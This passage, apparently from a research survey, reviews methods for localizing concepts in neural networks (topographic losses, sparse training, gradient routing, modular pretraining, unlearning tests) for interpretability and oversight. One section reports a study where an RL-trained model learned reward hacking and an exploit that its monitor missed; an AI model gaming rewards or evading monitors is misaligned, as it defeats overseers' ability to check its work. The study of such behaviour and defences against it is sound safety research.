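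The SAE results are difficult to use. Ranka and colleagues describe an SAE with 2,048 entries that keeps 32 active per token, but the counts of active entries they report are above 1,100. The counts better fit another SAE in their appendix, which has 1,536 entries and a penalty on their activations. If they came from that SAE, 74% to 85% of its entries were active on a typical token, so it was not sparse and the 11% drop is weak evidence about superposition. Accuracy is also a confounder, since it explained 72% of the variation in the counts across the nine networks.

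Their spatial loss is not the published TopoLoss, so the results do not apply directly to the networks of Deb and colleagues. The negative result for single units is fairly firm, while the positive result for the influence of the most active units is tentative. No one has yet tested in these networks whether a compact patch of the sheet has a special causal role.

### Circuit discovery with brain-inspired modular training

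Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) is better suited to separating the effects of locality and sparsity, because researchers can remove its sparsity penalty, distance term and swaps separately. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) does this with small networks that classify handwritten digits.

Nainani looked for the units that detect closed circles and those that detect straight lines. For circles, Nainani used pairs of similar digits, such as 3 and 8. For each unit, a program copied the activation from the run on an 8 into the run on a 3 and measured how far the output scores still were from those for the 8. The units in each layer that left the smallest gap formed the circuit. In the table, the score gap is the distance between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, so lower is better.

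| Training | Score gap, circles | Score gap, lines | Connections in the circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| Sparsity penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
| Sparsity and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
| Sparsity and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

Nainani concludes that BIMT does best on every measure, and it does have the best averages. But the sparsity penalty alone produces 86% of the total reduction in the score gap for circles and 99% for lines. For lines, the difference between BIMT and the sparsity penalty alone is far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.3 in each figure. The difference is clearer for circles, so locality may have helped there.

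The other two measures add little. The search was less than 2% faster for circles than in the ordinary network, because the program still checks every unit instead of using the layout. The smaller number of connections is partly automatic. The method keeps a fixed number of units per layer, so a network with few remaining weights will have few connections between them. The distance term also adds to the total penalty on the weights, which makes the whole network sparser. A fairer baseline would strengthen the plain sparsity penalty until both networks had the same number of connections.

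The score gap is measured in raw output scores, which penalties on weights can shrink, so part of the large gap in the ordinary network may come from the larger scale of its scores. Nainani also trained only one network of each kind and resampled only the test images, so the uncertainties don't include variation between training runs. Nainani also warns that modular training might pack unrelated functions into the few remaining units, in which case a small circuit would still be hard to understand.

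There is better evidence that locality helps to form modules. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a similar method to networks that learn by trial and error to move through small grid worlds. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. With a strong penalty on connection length, separate modules formed for movement along each axis, though success fell moderately. Removing either the distance weighting or the relocation of units made the networks less modular, so sparsity alone did not produce the full effect.

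Soligo and colleagues' program for finding the modules did not need the layout, however. It searched for groups of strongly connected units and checked whether the units in each group had correlated activations. They then changed each module's weights to confirm its function. In one task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, because movement along either axis depends on it. These tasks divide naturally by axis, and it is unclear how much locality would help in a task that does not.

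### Sparse networks without positions

If most of the benefit comes from sparsity, networks without a sheet should show it too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with the activations of all other units fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

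Some of these circuits are small enough to follow by hand. The one that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to choose the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could trace them without a spatial layout.

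A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and mislead the model. It did, and very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is more convincing than an intelligible diagram, because an explanation that only looked plausible would probably not have predicted a new error.

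Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and some of their units are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the main advantage of sparse models as certainty that there are few interactions between units. A spatial loss does not guarantee this, because a smooth layer can be fully connected.

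Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the difference in size but found circuits that did not match what the full model does. One test used a nonsensical task, producing "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful.

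Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, without choosing tasks in advance, and had a language model describe the text where the removal mattered. To check a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The models with 9.6% and 1.5% give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. This comparison is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to describe, though most weights in the sparse models still failed.

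Removing weights after training does not have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights in a trained vision transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. The weights became more modular, and the modularity gap between them and shuffled weights rose from 0.27 to 0.54 and 1.03, respectively. But the circuit for a typical class grew slightly, from 15.0% of the nodes to between 15.6% and 15.9%. Zhang suggests that training under a constraint can reorganize a computation, whereas removing weights later leaves the old organization in place. Zhang also reviews a related result in which training image networks to form well-separated clusters made circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialized for particular classes.

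Ordinary language models may already have compact circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP units are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. A topographic network should therefore have to improve on what current methods can find in an ordinary network, not just on random sets of units.

### Why a tidy patch can still mix features

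Superposition can persist in a smooth patch because a spatial loss compares units with one another and does not penalize a unit for responding to several features. Suppose two neighbouring units represent three features that rarely occur together:

| | Dogs | Cars | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to unit A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weight to unit B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two units' weights have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a spatial loss would be low, yet both units respond to all three features. The next layer can still distinguish the features when they occur alone, because dogs activate A more, text activates B more, and cars activate both equally. But when dogs and text occur together, both activations are 1.6, the same as for cars at double strength. The same kind of ambiguity occurs in an untidy layer. Deleting the patch would also remove all three features.

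Smoothness could even increase superposition. If neighbouring units become more alike, the layer has fewer independent directions, but the task may require as many features as before. In the experiment by Ranka and colleagues, the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142 under the strongest loss. Unless the network also dropped some features, it had to fit them into a smaller space. The slightly lower accuracy suggests that it may have dropped some, but nobody has measured how much the network dropped features and how much it packed them more tightly.

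### What a decisive test would need

The topographic and ordinary networks should be equally accurate, because a network that has learned fewer distinctions may have simpler circuits for that reason alone. Ranka and colleagues would therefore need ordinary networks with about 59.6% accuracy, which they could get by stopping training early. The circuits should also reproduce the behavior of their own networks equally well, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. If the topographic networks are trained with a wiring penalty, the two kinds of network also need the same number of nonzero weights.

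Differences in training can be just as important. Zhang retrained the original vision transformer without removing any weights, and the average ability of its key units to distinguish a class fell from 0.853 to 0.773. The pruned and retrained network scored 0.791. Comparing that network only with the original would have wrongly attributed the drop to pruning rather than retraining. The same problem arises when researchers add a spatial loss to a pretrained model, so the control should be that model given the same additional training without the spatial loss.

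Another control is an ordinary network with a layout fitted after training, like those of Krug and colleagues. An experimenter would use the same rule to choose patches on this layout and on the topographic network's sheet. If patches from both networks work equally well, the spatial loss has no advantage over fitting a layout after training, which does not reduce accuracy. Ranka and colleagues list this control as future work.

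A test of whether position matters should compare a contiguous patch of units with scattered units from the same network that are equally active for the class and whose activations change equally when patched. Choosing the patches on one set of images and testing them on another would guard against a lucky selection. Matching was informative in Zhang's experiments, where restoring the removed weights within a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring equally many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. One comparison also matched the weights by layer and by the score used to decide which weights to remove.

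The number of networks matters more than the number of classes or images. With three pairs of networks, the average difference must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach a p-value of 0.05. With ten pairs, 0.7 times the standard deviation is enough.

A test with people could use the same networks. Half of the participants would see the real map and half would see one with the units' positions shuffled. In both maps, the same colours would show each unit's preferences. The participants would then predict which classes the network would misclassify if a marked set of units were deleted. If those with the real map were more accurate, or equally accurate in less time, the layout would have helped them understand the network.

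## Placing chosen concepts in known locations for oversight

To oversee a network by location, an inspector has to know in advance where a concept or capability sits, read it reliably there, and be able to remove it without much other damage. A smooth map alone is not enough for this, because training determines where a concept such as virology ends up on the sheet, and the location may differ between runs. The inspector would have to search each new network for the right region, much as researchers search for SAE features. The patching result of Ranka and colleagues does not remove this need, because they found the influential units by their activity, not their position.

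Several groups choose where to place a concept before training. They can reserve any set of units or weights for it, and most of their methods don't arrange units on a sheet.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight from every example. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. For a unit v, the routed gradient is

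∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v),

where the sum runs over the units u that receive v's output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so all the units still contribute to the prediction.

Suppose an output is the sum of two units, y = w₁x + w₂x, and the network should learn to output 1 when x is 1. Both weights start at 0, the loss is ½(y − 1)², and the learning rate is 0.5. One ordinary step moves both weights to 0.5, so deleting unit 1 leaves half of the response. If the mask lets only unit 1 learn, repeated steps move w₁ towards 1 and leave w₂ at 0, so deleting unit 1 removes the whole response.

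The method can also help when labels are incomplete. Suppose there are two such examples and only the first has a label. Training on the labelled example moves w₁ to 0.5, which leaves half of the error. The unlabelled example then updates both units, so the weights end at 0.75 and 0.25, and deleting unit 1 leaves a quarter of the response. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If the labelled example were filtered out before training, the network would learn the whole response from the unlabelled one. Absorption depends on the reserved units learning early. If the unlabelled example comes first, both weights reach 0.5, no error remains, and the labelled example does not change the weights.

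Their first experiment used an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was almost constant. This separation is notable because an autoencoder trained on only one of the two groups can reconstruct the other fairly well.

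"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" trained a language model with 303 million parameters in which, wherever the next token was "California", the gradient could pass only through coordinate 0 of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with this coordinate were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, which had not been routed. Increasing the coordinate's value made the model write about California. Routing fixed where the concept was placed but not which related concepts training would place there too, so deleting the coordinate might also affect Texas.

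To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues added units to some layers, routed the relevant data to them during training and deleted them afterwards. They tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, trying to make it forget stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of the capability than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest or tree stories. However, performance on other stories fell as the amount of routed data rose. When all the forest and tree stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best.

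Their largest model had 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value on biology text from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and on general web text.

| Stage | Biology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the units | +1.687 | +1.939 |
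| After 32 steps of repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents | +0.182 | +0.032 |

Deleting the reserved units at first harmed performance on general text even more than on biology text, so the model was using those units for much more than virology. Most of this damage was repairable. The remaining difference is good evidence that the model had lost something specific, and it hardly changed when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation. But a loss increase of 0.182 falls far short of showing that the model could no longer help with a dangerous task.

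### Larger models and finer divisions

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to block updates to the weights outside the reserved region instead of blocking the gradients that pass through units. They also switched the reserved region off when the model trained on data known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network would learn to work without it.

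They first tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each block. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

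Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. A provider could leave the virology module on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. With complete labels, modular models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters came close to models trained on filtered data. The modular method needed one training run instead of five. Small LoRA adapters added to a model trained without the sensitive data did about as well.

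The advantage of routing appeared when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On the removed subjects, the score was 0.60 with routed modules and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. The routed model therefore kept considerable ability on these subjects, though much of it is probably general skill with language, which deleting a virology module would not remove. The evidence is also weaker at the largest sizes, with only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

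In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided the data much more finely, treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source for a billion-parameter model. They built on their earlier *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which argues that memorized text can be removed only to a limited extent after ordinary training, because it depends on the same parts of the model as general skills. Each MLP layer in the new model has 500 units that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 units from the pool to be active when the model trains on that article. Anyone who knows the title can therefore compute which units were picked.

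Each unit in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only 1.25 of their 100 units on average. A fact found in just one article tends to be stored in that article's units, because they receive fewer conflicting updates than the shared units. This layout is the opposite of a topographic one because articles on related subjects get unrelated sets of units, which makes it easier to remove one article's facts without harming the other's.

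To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues activated the units of the most similar other article in place of its own. Facts found only in the forgotten article mostly disappeared, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. Both results matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two standard methods applied after training damaged shared and unique facts at about the same rate. But switching units off leaves the article in the weights, so someone with a copy of the model could switch them on again. Setting the units' weights to zero would be permanent, but it would slightly damage the model's memory of many other articles.

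#### Routing a behaviour

Routing can also separate behaviours. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to exploit flaws in its scoring, known as reward hacking. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied this using a monitor that could detect only some of the exploits. When they penalized flagged attempts, an 8-billion-parameter model learned an exploit that the monitor missed and used it on about 26% of attempts.

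They then let attempts flagged by the monitor train only a removable set of units. Before they deleted these units, the model used the detectable exploit on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, exploits of all kinds nearly vanished, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had before training. The monitor did not affect the reward, so evading it did not earn the model a higher one.

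This can fail if the model comes to use exploits on every attempt, because it then never practises the real task. Useful skills can also end up in the removable units and be lost when those units are removed. And what these units learn from detected exploits may not cover undetected ones. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties teach evasion, so their results do not show how often routing would be the better choice in practice.

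### Fixing a direction for a concept

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, assign a concept to a direction in activation space. Their networks are tiny autoencoders that reconstruct colours from their red, green and blue values. Each colour becomes a vector ẑ of length 1 with four or five coordinates. For a few examples labelled "red", training adds the loss

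1 − ẑ · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0),

which is lowest when the vector lies exactly on the first axis. Another term spreads colours apart by penalizing the 100th power of the dot product of each pair. Two vectors with a dot product of 0.99 add 0.37 to this penalty, while two with a dot product of 0.9 add almost nothing. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had a "red" label, and the labels were noisy.

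Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways to remove red. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of ẑ that lies along the red direction, whereas ablation permanently sets that coordinate's weights to zero. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error.

| Network and intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple and greys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, suppression | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored, ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0 |
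| Anchored and isolated, suppression | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored and isolated, ablation | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing pure red with a random colour would give an average error of 1/3, so ablation removed practically all information about red. In the first network it also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, which probably used the negative end of the same axis. Knowing where a concept is therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing else is there. The isolated network avoided this problem with extra terms that pushed all colours away from the red axis, while the labels pulled red back.

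These results come from the most selective network in each experiment, which the researchers chose from those with the best trade-offs among 60. Across all 60, selectivity varied much more for ablation in the isolated design than for suppression in the simpler one. Colours also have an obvious geometry, and it is easy to decide which are red. Fraser and Wielopolski have not tested the method in transformers, where labels for a concept such as deception would be harder to obtain and the network could carry the same information along other directions.

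### Named concept units

A model can also have named units from the start. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a layer of concepts just before its output. Guide Labs used an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to predict these labels along with the text. The score of each possible output token is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a residual. An overseer can look up a concept by name, see how much it contributed and change its strength. The concepts are not arranged on a sheet, and neighbouring entries need not be related.

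Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, reports from its own measurements that the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its measurements also indicate that in larger models, more of the prediction passes through the concepts and less through the residual.

The exact sum shows what each named concept contributed, but the concept may also influence the output through the other two parts. Suppose the output vector for "virus" is (1, 1), the named concept "virology" contributes (2, 0), and an unnamed concept contributes (0, 1.5), for a score of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Deleting "virology" still leaves the 1.5 from the unnamed concept, even though the two contributions are perpendicular. The layers below the concept layer are also an ordinary transformer, so the names do not show where the model identifies a text as being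 about virology.

### Testing what is left outside the region

Removal by location is useful only if the rest of the network lacks the capability. Low leakage from unlabelled Spanish supports this assumption, but it is less certain that absorption explains the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates than English text in the reserved units, as absorption predicts, and that the difference was small in the other units. Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation like this in their exploratory experiments, and Roland and colleagues say that absorption still needs direct investigation. Unlabelled text in a second language may also be an easy case because it looks very different from the rest of the data. Harmful details in an otherwise ordinary chemistry article could be harder to absorb.

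Knowledge can also remain because the rest of the data imply it. Ghosal and colleagues found that their model could still predict some facts that appeared only in the forgotten article, and so could the model retrained without that article. The remaining articles were enough to infer these facts, so no choice of units would solve this. Someone can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

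#### Finding the location afterwards

If researchers don't assign a concept to a location, they have to find where the trained model stores it, and it is hard to check whether they found the right place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the location is known. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of invented people. For most of the weights, training on each group of people could change only a randomly chosen 5%. They then applied three existing methods for removing knowledge and checked whether these changed the weights assigned to the details being removed.

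The score is the probability that a weight that stores the details changed more than one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the correct location in advance scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest addresses after Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details. But for phone and licence numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. Knowing the correct location therefore helps, but a method can sometimes hide information robustly without it.

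#### Recovery by brief retraining

Brief retraining is a useful test because a model that has only learned to suppress a capability often recovers it quickly. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles, counting the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. Their comparison included RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text.

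| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing and deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Recovery after routing was about as slow as in models trained without the filtered articles. Removal can't do better than this, since any model can learn biology from enough new text. The routed model had a small head start because its general performance was slightly worse, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training computation. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with the weaker filter. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar contrast when removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning reversed a standard removal method within 10 steps, while their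 model relearned the books at about the same rate as one never trained on them.

#### Damage to related abilities

Removing a capability also harms abilities that depend on the same representations. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model and kept the data and removal methods fixed. Under all three methods, models with less overlap between their representations retained more of what they were meant to keep. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on topographic networks, where a spatial loss could increase both overlap and superposition.

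Vaccine research and biological weapon design draw on much of the same biology, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate such subjects cleanly by any method. Routing can control where a model learns something, but someone still has to decide which knowledge belongs in the removable part.

### Topographic maps as a tool for oversight

Experiments on assigned locations have mostly tested removal and steering, while monitoring remains a proposal. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a reserved region could reveal that a model is using the corresponding capability, so that a provider could restrict access to it. They did not measure how often this signal would be correct. It would miss any use of the capability by units elsewhere, and harmless requests could also trigger it. For example, mentions of Texas might activate the coordinate reserved for California.

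Suppressing harmful clusters in a topographic model has also only been proposed. In the closest demonstration, AlKhamissi and colleagues nearly eliminated face identification in Topo-Omni by suppressing its most face-selective units. Faces are a convenient target because researchers can find the relevant units with standard sets of pictures. For a capability such as planning a cyberattack, they would need a comparable test to find the cluster, and would then have to show that brief retraining doesn't restore the capability.

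No published study appears to have used the map of a topographically trained network to monitor or audit it. Krug and colleagues came closest, using maps to reveal deliberately introduced labelling errors, but they fitted the layout after training the network normally.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by routing chosen data to a fixed patch of the sheet while a spatial loss arranges the units around it. Overseers would know where the patch was, and could look beside it for related, unlabeled capabilities that might form there. The spatial loss could also draw useful knowledge into the patch, so that deleting the patch would do more damage. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by routing the same data to an equal number of scattered units in a second network, then comparing what each network loses when those units are deleted and what it recovers after retraining.
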